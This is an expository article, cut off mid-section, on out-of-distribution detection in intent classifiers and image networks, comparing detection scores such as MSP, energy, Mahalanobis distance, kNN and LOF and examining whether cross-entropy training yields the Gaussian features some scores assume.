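# Out-of-distribution detection without labelled outliers: when the training objective and the detection score do not match

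## What is out-of-distribution detection without labelled outliers?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution of a model's training data. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes and assigns one of them to every input. In use, it also receives inputs that belong to none of these classes, and it still assigns them one, often with high confidence. A detector adds a second decision, which is whether to accept the input as in-distribution (ID) or flag it as OOD. When an input is flagged, the system can ask the user to rephrase, pass the case to a person, or do nothing. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel set out the usual baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits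 them with naming the task.

Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, distinguish two ways an input can be unfamiliar. The first is a change of meaning, where the input belongs to a class absent from training. The second is a change of domain or style, where the class appeared in training and only the wording or setting is new. Most work on detection, and nearly all of the dispute about training objectives and scores, concerns new classes.

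### A banking assistant with 77 intents

A bank's customer-service assistant first has to work out the intent of each message, meaning what the customer wants done. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released a dataset for this task in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, with 13,083 customer queries sorted into 77 intents. The intents are finely distinguished. For example, asking for help finding a lost card is one intent, and asking whether a card still works after finding it again is another.

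If a customer asks how their sports teams are doing, none of the 77 intents fits, but the classifier will still pick one, and the assistant may start blocking a card. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, point out that this kind of mistake is worse than rejecting a supported request, because the customer gets a completely wrong response. After a rejection, the customer gets a fallback message and tries again.

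The training data consist of inputs with labels from 1 to K, where K is 77 here. The test data may also carry the label K + 1, which covers all other inputs, however varied they are. This makes the task difficult because the system must choose among 78 labels after seeing examples of only 77.

The usual solution has two stages. In the first, an encoder, such as the pretrained language model BERT, turns each query into a vector h of several hundred numbers, called the query's features. A classification layer then computes a probability for each intent, p = softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are learned weights. Training on the labelled queries adjusts the encoder and this layer together, normally to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct intent.

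The second stage starts after training. A scoring function takes the features of a new query, or the probabilities computed from them, and returns a single number. A threshold on that number separates ID from OOD queries. Lang and colleagues write the detector as f(x) = d(g(x)), where g is the encoder and d is the scoring function. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest of the 77 probabilities. Other scores measure how far the query's features lie from the training features, or how sparse the training features are around them.

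Because training and scoring are separate stages, one can change the score without retraining the network. In *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2021) train an intent classifier and then try three scores on it. This separation is convenient, but it also lets researchers choose a score without checking whether it suits the features.

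Setting the threshold does not require outliers either. Suppose the bank holds back 1,000 labelled queries from training, computes an unusualness score for each, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and puts the threshold just above the 950th. About one legitimate query in twenty will then be rejected. The bank can choose this rate in advance, but it cannot tell from its own data how many foreign requests will be accepted. In *UniNL*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead pick the threshold that gives the best classification result for the known intents on validation data. This threshold may still reject some queries, because rejecting a query that the classifier would have put under the wrong intent improves the result for that intent.

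Methods described as using no outliers often do use them after training, to set a threshold or tune the score. Larson and colleagues chose their threshold on validation data that included out-of-scope queries. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) did not change the trained network, but they used 1,000 held-out images from each outlier dataset to tune two settings of their score, though they report that the choice of outliers for tuning seemed not to matter.

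### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

Papers on dialogue systems call this setting unsupervised OOD detection. Zeng and colleagues and Mou and colleagues both use the term to mean that no labelled outliers are available for training, although every ID query has an intent label. The name may seem odd to readers from other fields because the method still learns from thousands of human labels.

In other work, the missing labels are the class labels of the in-distribution (ID) data. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) defines detection with and without ID labels as separate problems. Outliers can still be used without class labels, and Lang and colleagues describe a loss for training on known outliers when the ID data are unlabelled.

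Other methods use neither class labels nor outliers. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) study these methods, such as training a network on unlabelled images through a substitute task and then applying a distance score to its features. They prove that such a detector must fail when the substitute task is unrelated to the labels that separate ID from OOD. Confusingly, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls training on ID data alone "semi-supervised". The mismatch between objective and score is mainly a problem in the dialogue papers' setting, which has class labels but no labelled outliers.

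The alternative is to train on outliers, as Larson and colleagues did when they gave their classifier a 151st class of out-of-scope queries. Extra outliers tend to help, but *LoD* (2025) notes that they are laborious to collect and may not match those seen in use.

### Measuring a detector

Two common measures of how well a score detects outliers are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of outliers wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

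Two detectors with the same AUROC can have different FPR95s. Suppose both give twenty ID queries unusualness scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. A threshold of 19 accepts nineteen of them, or 95%. Detector A gives four outliers the scores 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The first scores higher than 12 of the ID queries, the second higher than 18, and the last two higher than all 20. Outliers therefore score higher in 70 of the 80 possible comparisons, and the AUROC is 87.5%. Two of the four fall below the threshold, so FPR95 is 50%. Detector B gives the outliers 10.5, 25, 30 and 35. They also score higher in 70 of the 80 comparisons, but only one falls below the threshold, so FPR95 is 25%.

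| | Outlier scores | AUROC | FPR95 | OOD recall | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 12.5, 18.5, 25, 30 | 87.5% | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Detector B | 10.5, 25, 30, 35 | 87.5% | 25% | 75% | 75% |

Detectors with the same AUROC can therefore fail at rather different rates, and a high AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. When Liang and colleagues ran MSP on a network trained on small photographs, with crops from another image collection as outliers, the AUROC was 95.3%, but 34.7% of the outliers passed at the 95% threshold.

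The last two columns contain the measures that dialogue papers tend to report. OOD recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags; at the 95% threshold, it equals 100% minus FPR95. OOD precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and OOD F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Detector A flags three queries, two of them correctly, which gives a precision of 67% and an F1 of 57%.

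Unlike AUROC and FPR95, F1 depends on how many outliers the test set contains. If the test set had forty outliers instead of four, with their scores distributed the same way, detector A's F1 would rise to 66% even though the detector would be no better. F1 also depends on the chosen threshold, so a higher F1 does not by itself show that a score separates ID from OOD data better.

### The datasets

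Dialogue research often uses the same three collections of short texts, and *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still uses all three. CLINC150, from Larson and colleagues, has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in ten domains, including travel and cooking. It also has 1,200 real out-of-scope queries, some of which crowd workers wrote when they tried and failed to express a given intent. The standard split puts 1,000 of these in the test set, along with 4,500 in-distribution queries. A smaller version, CLINC-Small, has 50 training queries per intent instead of 100.

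Neither Banking, the dataset behind the assistant above, nor StackOverflow, a set of 20,000 titles of technical questions in 20 classes, comes with outliers, so researchers create them by hiding classes. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, train on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes and bring the others back at test time as a single unknown class. On Banking, their method reaches an OOD F1 of 84.56 with 25% of the classes known and 66.47 with 75% known. Some of that drop may reflect a harder problem, but some of it occurs because unknown queries shrink from roughly three quarters of the test set to one quarter.

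Comparisons between papers need similar care. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 out-of-scope queries of CLINC150 into the test set, which changes the share of outliers. Zeng and colleagues report an OOD F1 of 34.91 on CLINC150 for MSP on a cross-entropy network with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Mou and colleagues report 54.90 for nominally the same combination, with a threshold fitted on validation data. The threshold is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Mou and colleagues also report higher accuracy on ID queries (91.21% against 85.76%). Changing the threshold on the same network should raise ID accuracy only if fewer outliers are detected.

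In vision, the standard ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The outliers usually come from a different dataset.

How hard an outlier is to detect depends partly on how closely it resembles the training classes. Researchers call close ones near-OOD and plainly different ones far-OOD. For the bank, a request for a banking service it doesn't offer is near-OOD, and a request for an online TV show is far-OOD. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* From the 15 intents in the banking domain of CLINC150, they held out five that resembled some of the other ten, as near outliers. They then trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on five examples of each known intent. It detected 97.0% of the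 far outliers but 78.4% of the near ones, at the same accuracy on known intents.

Whether outliers are near or far depends on the training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measures the distance between image datasets instead of judging it by eye, and adds a middle group. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, is in the middle group for CIFAR but is far for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Far outliers can also be hard to detect. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, MSP on one CIFAR-100 network let through 95.4% of images of pure Gaussian noise at the 95% threshold, compared with 67.8% of crops from TinyImageNet.

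### The claimed mismatch

In 2022, Mou and colleagues argued that earlier unsupervised methods had improved either the features or the score, but that none had considered how to fit one to the other. Their main example is Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA), which is what dialogue papers call the Mahalanobis score. It measures the distance from a query's features to the nearest class mean, scaled by a covariance that all classes share. The score treats each intent's features as Gaussian. However, the networks it was used with had been trained with cross-entropy or with supervised contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Neither loss guarantees that each intent's features will be Gaussian.

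Mou and colleagues make the same complaint about the local outlier factor, a score that compares the density of points around a query with the density around its neighbours. Earlier work using this score trained its features with a loss that widens the margins between classes. They argue that this loss does not teach the network to tell classes apart within a neighbourhood. They propose a loss and a score that both work on nearest neighbours, and report better detection when the two are used together.

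Cross-entropy does not guarantee Gaussian features, because its formula has no term for the shape of a class's feature cloud. In their appendix, Mou and colleagues make the stronger claim that cross-entropy features cannot satisfy the Gaussian assumption. Testing that claim requires measuring the features of trained networks, since training can produce a regularity that the loss does not specify. Their conclusion that this mismatch limits detection needs separate evidence. A detector only has to rank outliers as more unusual than ID inputs, and a distance based on the wrong shape may still do that well enough. Perfectly Gaussian clouds also do not help detect an outlier whose features fall inside one of them.

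## What does each detection score assume about the features?

Mou and colleagues criticized two scores, but every detection score depends on some property of the features. A score can separate familiar from unfamiliar queries only if the two groups differ in what its formula measures. Some scores use the features h directly, and others use the logits, which are the classifier's raw outputs before softmax. The logits are f(h) = Wh + b, with one value fⱼ = wⱼᵀh + bⱼ for each class j. Papers differ on whether a high score means familiar or unfamiliar, so the direction needs checking in each paper.

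### Scores computed from the logits

MSP is the largest of the values exp(fⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ), where fⱼ is the logit for class j. Using it as a detection score assumes that uncertainty between the known classes is a sign that the input belongs to none of them. The formula doesn't measure distance from the training data. If a query's features keep their direction but grow t times longer, the gaps between the logits also grow roughly t times, and the top probability approaches 1 as t increases, however far the query moves from every training example. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show a real case in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave an SVHN photograph a top probability of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image.

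MSP can also flag in-distribution inputs as out-of-distribution. A customer's message that fits two supported intents equally well gets a low top probability, although the bank handles both.

Liu and colleagues replace MSP with the energy score, E(h) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(h)), where low energy means familiar. (A temperature setting can rescale the logits, but they leave it at 1.) The negative energy is the log-sum-exp of the logits, a smooth version of their maximum. The two scores are closely related:

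log MSP = max f − logsumexp f

MSP therefore depends only on how far the top logit exceeds the others, not on the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves MSP unchanged but raises the log-sum-exp by 5. The log-sum-exp was 7.11 for the SVHN photograph above and 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image, so energy separates two images that MSP barely distinguishes.

The energy score assumes that the general level of the logits tracks how common an input is. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) gives the usual reasoning. An input's density is the sum of its joint densities with each class. In an energy-based model, each joint density is proportional to the exponential of a negative energy, and the logits can serve as those negative energies. The log-sum-exp of the logits is then the log density of the input, up to a constant.

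However, cross-entropy training does not fit that joint density. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number a(h) to every logit does not change those probabilities, even if a(h) varies from one input to the next, but it changes the log-sum-exp by a(h). Two networks with identical class probabilities and losses can therefore rank the same inputs differently by energy.

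Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of training inputs overall, as it should, because the gradient of the loss pushes the correct logit up and the others down. A small step on the logits supports this. If pⱼ is the probability of class j and y is the correct class, the step changes the log-sum-exp in proportion to p_y − Σⱼ pⱼ², which is never negative once the correct class has the highest probability. But the argument covers only training inputs, and training uses no outliers.

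The energy score's results are good but uneven. On the CIFAR-10 network, it cut average FPR95 across six outlier datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised average AUROC by only about one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%. AUROC fell on two of the six datasets, from 88.50% to 85.22% on a set of texture photographs and from 91.89% to 90.96% on SVHN, the source of the illustrative photograph.

### Gaussian classes and the Mahalanobis score

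Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance in feature space instead. They compute the mean μⱼ of each class's training features, and then one covariance matrix S from the deviations of all training features from their own class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

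d²(h) = minⱼ (h − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μⱼ)

The inverse covariance scales distance from the mean relative to the features' usual spread in each direction. If the features have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another, moving 3 units from the mean adds 1 to the squared distance along the first axis and 9 along the second. Replacing S with the identity matrix gives the Euclidean distance.

Sharing one covariance means assuming that the classes' Gaussian clouds all have the same shape, size and orientation. Lee and colleagues justify this model by a link with the softmax classifier. Let πⱼ be the share of inputs in class j. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class j given h is πⱼ times the class's Gaussian density at h, divided by the sum of such terms over all classes. The exponent of each Gaussian expands to

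−½(h − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μⱼ) = −½hᵀS⁻¹h + μⱼᵀS⁻¹h − ½μⱼᵀS⁻¹μⱼ

Because the classes share S, the term −½hᵀS⁻¹h is the same for all of them and cancels from the ratio. This leaves a softmax over linear logits, with weights wⱼ = S⁻¹μⱼ and biases bⱼ = −½μⱼᵀS⁻¹μⱼ + log πⱼ. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms would not cancel and the boundaries between classes would generally curve.

Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also follow Gaussian distributions. But the derivation shows only that Gaussian classes lead to a linear softmax, not the reverse. The shared factor exp(−½hᵀS⁻¹h) in the class densities above can be replaced with any other positive function of h that keeps each density's integral finite. Once each density is rescaled to integrate to 1, the correct classifier is still a linear softmax with the same weights, and only the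 biases differ. A linear classification layer is therefore compatible with infinitely many non-Gaussian feature distributions.

They also found in experiments that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, gave about the same accuracy as the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is good evidence that the means and the covariance hold enough information to tell the known classes apart, but weaker evidence about the edges of each class's feature distribution, where a detector has to place its threshold.

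### What energy leaves out

The cancelled term matters for detection even though it doesn't matter for classification. Putting it back gives the log density of the features under the Gaussian model:

log p(h) = logsumexp f(h) − ½hᵀS⁻¹h + constant

The energy score uses the first term on the right and omits the second, so it does not measure density even if the features are exactly Gaussian and the classifier is exactly right. Far from the origin, the first term (the log-sum-exp) grows at most linearly with distance, while the omitted penalty grows quadratically.

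For example, if two equally likely classes in two dimensions have means (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and identity covariance, their logits at a point (x, y) are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, up to a shared constant. Neither logit depends on y.

| Point | Position | Top class probability | Log-sum-exp | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| B | (8, 0) | 1.0000 | 14.0 | 36 | −20.5 |
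| C | (2, 6) | 0.9997 | 2.0 | 36 | −20.5 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0.5 | −1.3 | 4 | −3.8 |

To accept 95% of inputs from these two classes, the threshold must be about 0.85 for MSP and about 5.6 for the squared distance. At these thresholds, MSP flags only D, and the Mahalanobis score flags B and C. B gets the most in-distribution energy score of the four points, although the density there is about 66 million times lower than at A. A and C get the same energy score because they have the same logits. In this symmetrical case, MSP and energy both depend only on how far x is from zero, so they rank all inputs in the same order. Energy can improve on MSP only when the class layout is less simple.

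Point D lies halfway between the classes, but about a quarter of genuine inputs fall in places of lower density, so a density-based score gives no grounds for rejecting it. In the bank example, D is like the message that fits two supported intents. That message is not out-of-distribution, although it would be sensible to ask the customer to clarify.

### GEM and its nearest-class limit

*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) uses a one-dimensional version of the same layout, with means at 2 and −2, to show that MSP stays near 1 above 4 and below −4, where data are scarce. It also shows that energy depends on how the logits are written. Linear logits give the same class probabilities as logits equal to −½dⱼ²(h), where dⱼ²(h) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from h to class j, but only the latter give an energy that follows the density.

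Their own score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), uses that second version:

GEM(h) = log Σⱼ exp(−½dⱼ²(h))

If the classes are equally common and the features in each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, GEM equals the log density of the features up to a constant. If some classes are more common than others, weighting each term by its class's share of the data preserves this equality.

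If we keep only the largest term of GEM's sum, which belongs to the nearest class, the score becomes −½d²(h) and ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis score does. The other terms can raise the score by at most log K, where K is the number of classes. At point D, GEM is −1.3 and the nearest-class version is −2. The gap of about 0.7 is log 2, the largest possible with two classes, because D is equally far from both means.

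That gap can reverse a ranking. The point (2, 1.9) has a squared distance of 3.61 from its nearest mean, so the Mahalanobis score ranks it as more familiar than D, whose squared distance is 4. GEM and the true density both rank D as more familiar, because both classes contribute inputs around it.

The correction made almost no difference with real networks. Morteza and Li compared the scores on the same networks and outlier datasets that Liu and colleagues used. FPR95 was 37.21% for GEM and 36.96% for Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10, and 57.03% and 57.01% on CIFAR-100. This is unsurprising in high dimensions. In a 512-dimensional Gaussian, half the squared distance from the mean averages 256, with a standard deviation of 16, so a correction of at most log 100, or 4.6, will seldom change which inputs cross the threshold.

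Energy did worse than both on CIFAR-100 (73.60%) but better than both on CIFAR-10 (33.01%). GEM's theoretical advantage depends on whether the Gaussian model is right for the network and whether low density is the right criterion for OOD detection.

### How the Mahalanobis score does in practice

Much of the Mahalanobis score's early reputation came from two additions to it. Lee and colleagues alter each test image slightly to make it look more familiar, which tends to separate in-distribution images further from outliers. They also compute the score at several layers of the network and combine the results with learned weights. The results for a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the outliers were as follows.

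| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN (Liang and colleagues' tuned score) | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with both additions | 3.6% | 99.1% |

Plain Mahalanobis did better than MSP but clearly worse than ODIN. Most of the improvement came from the additions, which Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers. They also tried replacing the real outliers with images altered by an adversarial attack. For CIFAR-10, detection was then only slightly worse, at least on one of their two network types. For a CIFAR-100 network of the other type, FPR95 on SVHN rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

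Neither addition carries over to intent classifiers, according to *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (2021). Low and high layers differ greatly in most of these models, and combining their distances directly makes detection much worse. The paper introduces a separate layered version for BERT-based models. Without it, dialogue systems are limited to the plain score on the last layer, which has the weakest results in the table above.

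Xu, He and colleagues (2020) applied that plain score to intents in *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*. They trained a recurrent network with some intents hidden and reported F1 on those intents. On SNIPS, a voice-assistant dataset, Mahalanobis distance reached 89.2 and Euclidean distance 85.6 with a quarter of the intents known. On the full CLINC150 data, the two differed by at most 0.6 points. On ATIS, a set of flight-booking requests, Euclidean distance was better with half the intents known (75.4 against 72.8) and with three quarters known (43.7 against 42.1).

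If the estimated covariance described the classes well, rescaling by it ought to help more reliably than this. The comparison with MSP in the same experiments is less informative because Xu and colleagues fixed MSP's threshold at 0.5. When a quarter of the seven SNIPS intents are known, there are only about two classes, and the top probability of two classes cannot fall below 0.5. MSP therefore could not flag any input as an outlier, and it scored 0.0.

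Estimating the covariance is a separate problem, even if the classes are Gaussian. RoBERTa's features have 768 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse when it is estimated from fewer than 769 examples. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) trained RoBERTa on five examples per intent from ROSTD, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant. AUROC was 84.98% when they computed the covariance from 60 points and used a substitute for the missing inverse. It rose to 98.92% when they computed the covariance from about 30,000 points, with the network still trained on five examples per intent.

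The features evidently already held the needed information. Most of the improvement came by 400 points, when the matrix still had no true inverse, so the lack of an inverse cannot be the whole explanation. A poor estimate of the spread seems to hurt detection whether or not the matrix has an inverse.

When no more data are available, Talur and colleagues mix the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes it invertible. With five examples per intent, this raised AUROC from 76.63% to 90.23% on SNIPS and from 94.34% to 94.84% on CLINC150. CLINC150 gained less because its 150 intents already supply 750 points. With ten examples per intent, the gain on CLINC150 disappeared. The correction moves the score part of the way towards Euclidean distance, so it loses some of the detail that distinguished the Mahalanobis score.

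### Scores based on neighbours

The kNN score drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, adopted it after a statistical test rejected normality for the class features they examined. They scale every feature vector to length 1, giving u = h/‖h‖, and score a test input by its distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

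rₖ(u) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

The distance rₖ from a test input to its kth nearest training point gives a rough density estimate. With n training points, the density at the input is about k/n divided by the volume of a region of radius rₖ. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on rₖ matches the best possible decision under that estimate, provided outliers are spread evenly over the regions where ID data are scarce.

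On the same cross-entropy network for CIFAR-10, kNN had an average FPR95 of 29.15% and Mahalanobis 37.94%, but Mahalanobis did better on three of the five outlier datasets. On SVHN it let through 9.24% of the outliers, against 27.97% for kNN. Its average was worse because of two scene datasets, Places365 (83.50% against 47.84%) and cropped LSUN images (67.73% against 18.50%). The gap between the averages was wider on ImageNet, at 87.43% for Mahalanobis and 54.68% for kNN. kNN, which drops the assumption about the shape of the feature distribution, did better on average, but that shape evidently held useful information about some outliers.

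kNN still requires distances that mean something. Suppose the bank's encoder responds mainly to the phrase "how are ... doing" and hardly at all to the nouns. A question about sports teams would then land among questions about pending transfers, and no choice of k could separate them. A single threshold also assumes that distances mean the same thing everywhere. If typical neighbours are 1 unit apart in one intent's cluster and 0.1 apart in another's, a foreign query 0.5 units from the tight cluster looks more familiar than an ordinary member of the loose one.

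The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for such differences. Let reach(a, b) be the distance between a and b, or b's distance to its own k-th neighbour if that is larger. The local density ρ(a) is 1 divided by the average reach from a to its k nearest neighbours, and then

LOF(a) = average of ρ(b)/ρ(a) over those neighbours b

A LOF near 1 means that the density around a is about the same as the density around its neighbours. In the example above, the foreign query has a LOF of about 5 and the ordinary member about 1, so LOF correctly scores the foreign query as more anomalous.

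LOF assumes that a point's density matters only relative to that of its neighbours, so differences in density between clusters can be ignored. This assumption fails if training has packed one class very tightly. If neighbours in that class are 0.05 apart, an in-distribution query 0.5 outside the cluster gets a LOF of about 10, while an outlier 4 units from a loose cluster with neighbours 1 apart gets about 4.

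Sun and colleagues ran LOF and kNN on the same CIFAR-10 features, from a network trained with supervised contrastive loss. LOF had an FPR95 of 40.06%, and kNN had 11.07%. LOF came closer to the alternatives on text. Xu and colleagues report that LOF reached an F1 of 91.3 on CLINC150 with a quarter of the intents known, using features from a loss that widens the margins between classes. Mahalanobis distance on their own network reached 91.4.

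Cosine similarity looks only at direction. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, compare a test input's features with those of every ID example in a validation set and keep the highest value of

cos(h, hᵢ) = hᵀhᵢ / (‖h‖‖hᵢ‖)

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so the cosine score ranks inputs exactly as kNN with k = 1 does on scaled features and the same reference examples. It assumes that the length of a feature vector doesn't indicate whether the input is familiar. In the two-dimensional example, the score would wrongly accept both B and C, because B lies in the same direction as A, and C in the same direction as (0.5, 1.5), an ordinary member of the first class. In hundreds of dimensions, an outlier is much less likely to share its direction with a training example by chance.

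Length carries information, since Sun and colleagues found that ID features tend to be longer than those of outliers. Discarding length was still essential for kNN, because two long ID vectors can be far apart even when their directions are similar. On ImageNet, scaling the features to the same length lowered FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.47%, which implies that kNN without scaling accepted about 99.5% of outliers.

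Energy makes better use of feature length. In a given direction, longer features usually have a larger top logit and so a lower energy, which means that outliers with short features are scored as unusual. Energy fails on point B because B is an outlier with very long features. If most real outliers have short features, as in the networks that Sun and colleagues examined, cases like B may be rare, which would help explain why energy works as well as it does despite the missing term.

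## Does cross-entropy training produce the Gaussian clusters that the Mahalanobis score assumes?

Cross-entropy does not determine the shape of each class's feature distribution. The loss depends on the features only through the class probabilities, and Gaussian classes with a shared covariance are one of many feature distributions that give a linear softmax. A good softmax classifier is therefore no evidence that the features are Gaussian. Gaussian classes are also compatible with the loss, so Mou and colleagues go too far when they claim that cross-entropy features cannot be Gaussian.

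Training also updates the encoder, so the loss has some influence over the features. But softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and with K classes those differences vary along at most K − 1 directions of feature space. For the bank's 77 intents, that is at most 76 directions in RoBERTa's 768-dimensional feature space. The loss doesn't change when features move along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 692, but the Mahalanobis score adds up deviations along all 768.

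Even in the directions that affect the loss, minimising it does not pull features towards their class mean. In the earlier example with class means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), an input of the first class has a loss of about 0.0003 at its own mean and about 10⁻¹⁴ at (8, 0). Moving further from the other class always lowers the loss, though by less and less. *Learning to Shape In-distribution Feature Space for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about classifiers that compare features with class centres. A feature vector can lie far from its class centre and still get the right label, as long as the other centres are farther away.

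### Different features, same loss

A small change to the two-class example makes the Mahalanobis score fail completely. The first coordinate is still Gaussian with variance 1 around 2 or −2, but the second is now +6 or −6 with equal chance in both classes. For the bank, the second coordinate might represent whether the customer wrote a question or an instruction, if customers did both equally often for every intent.

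The logits are still 2x − 2 and −2x − 2. They do not depend on y, so the class probabilities and the loss stay the same. No better classifier exists, because y carries no information about the class. The fitted means are still (2, 0) and (−2, 0), but the fitted variance of the second coordinate is now 36.

| Point | In the changed data | Top class probability | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest training point |
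|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | never occurs | 0.9997 | 0 | at least 6 |
| (2, 6) | typical | 0.9997 | 1 | close to 0 |

Every ID input has a second coordinate of ±6, which adds 36/36 = 1 to its squared distance. The point (2, 0) therefore has a smaller Mahalanobis distance than any input from the two classes, and any threshold that rejects it also rejects every ID input. A kNN score flags it easily. If the outliers all had a second coordinate of 0 and the same first coordinates as ID inputs, the Mahalanobis score would have an AUROC of about 20%, far below chance. MSP and energy would get 50%, and kNN would get close to 100% with enough training data.

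Comparing softmax accuracy with nearest-mean accuracy, as Lee and colleagues did, would not reveal this. In the changed example, both methods predict the same class for every input because their predictions depend only on the sign of x.

The example makes kNN look better than it is, because gaps are easy to find in two dimensions. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) considers 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube needs sides of 0.9958 to capture ten of them, so the neighbourhood covers nearly the full range of every dimension. Trained features are far from evenly spread, and kNN works on many real networks, but it can miss gaps that would be obvious in a two-dimensional plot.

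### Does training lower the estimated density?

Zhang and colleagues also make a stronger argument, that training works against the density that logit-based scores assume. The energy score treats Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) as proportional to the density of the input. Call the estimated density p̂(x) and the constant Z, so that Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) = Z p̂(x). For the correct class y,

log p(y | x) = f_y − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) = f_y − log(Z p̂(x))

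Training maximises the left-hand side. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training raises the correct logit while minimising the estimated density, and so moves the in-distribution data away from the assumed distribution.

The conclusion does not follow, because the log-sum-exp also includes the correct logit. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct. The log probability of the correct class is −0.408 and the log-sum-exp is 2.408. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the logits changes them to about 2.033, 0.976 and −0.009. The log probability rises to −0.390, but the log-sum-exp also rises, to 2.423. If the third class had been correct, the same step size would have lowered the log-sum-exp to 2.367. The argument can therefore describe inputs that the network still misclassifies, but not those whose correct class already has the highest probability.

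Liu and colleagues had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same identity, that training lowers the energy of ID inputs. The arithmetic supports their conclusion for correctly classified training inputs.

Z also changes during training. If the log-sum-exp rises by the same amount for every possible input, Z grows to match and the estimated density does not change. The log-sum-exp on training inputs alone is therefore not enough to tell whether their density rose or fell.

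Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to features, suggesting that it also undermines the Gaussian assumption. But that assumption can hold even when the log-sum-exp is not the log density, as in the original two-class example, where the features were exactly Gaussian. Their remark about correctly labelled features far from their class centre better supports their training method, which adds a term for how well features fit a chosen distribution.

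### Neural collapse and the inverse covariance

Cross-entropy loss does not specify the feature distribution, but training can still favour some distributions over others. The best-known example is neural collapse. If training continues after the network labels nearly every training example correctly, the features of each class tend to converge to their mean, and the class means tend to become evenly spaced.

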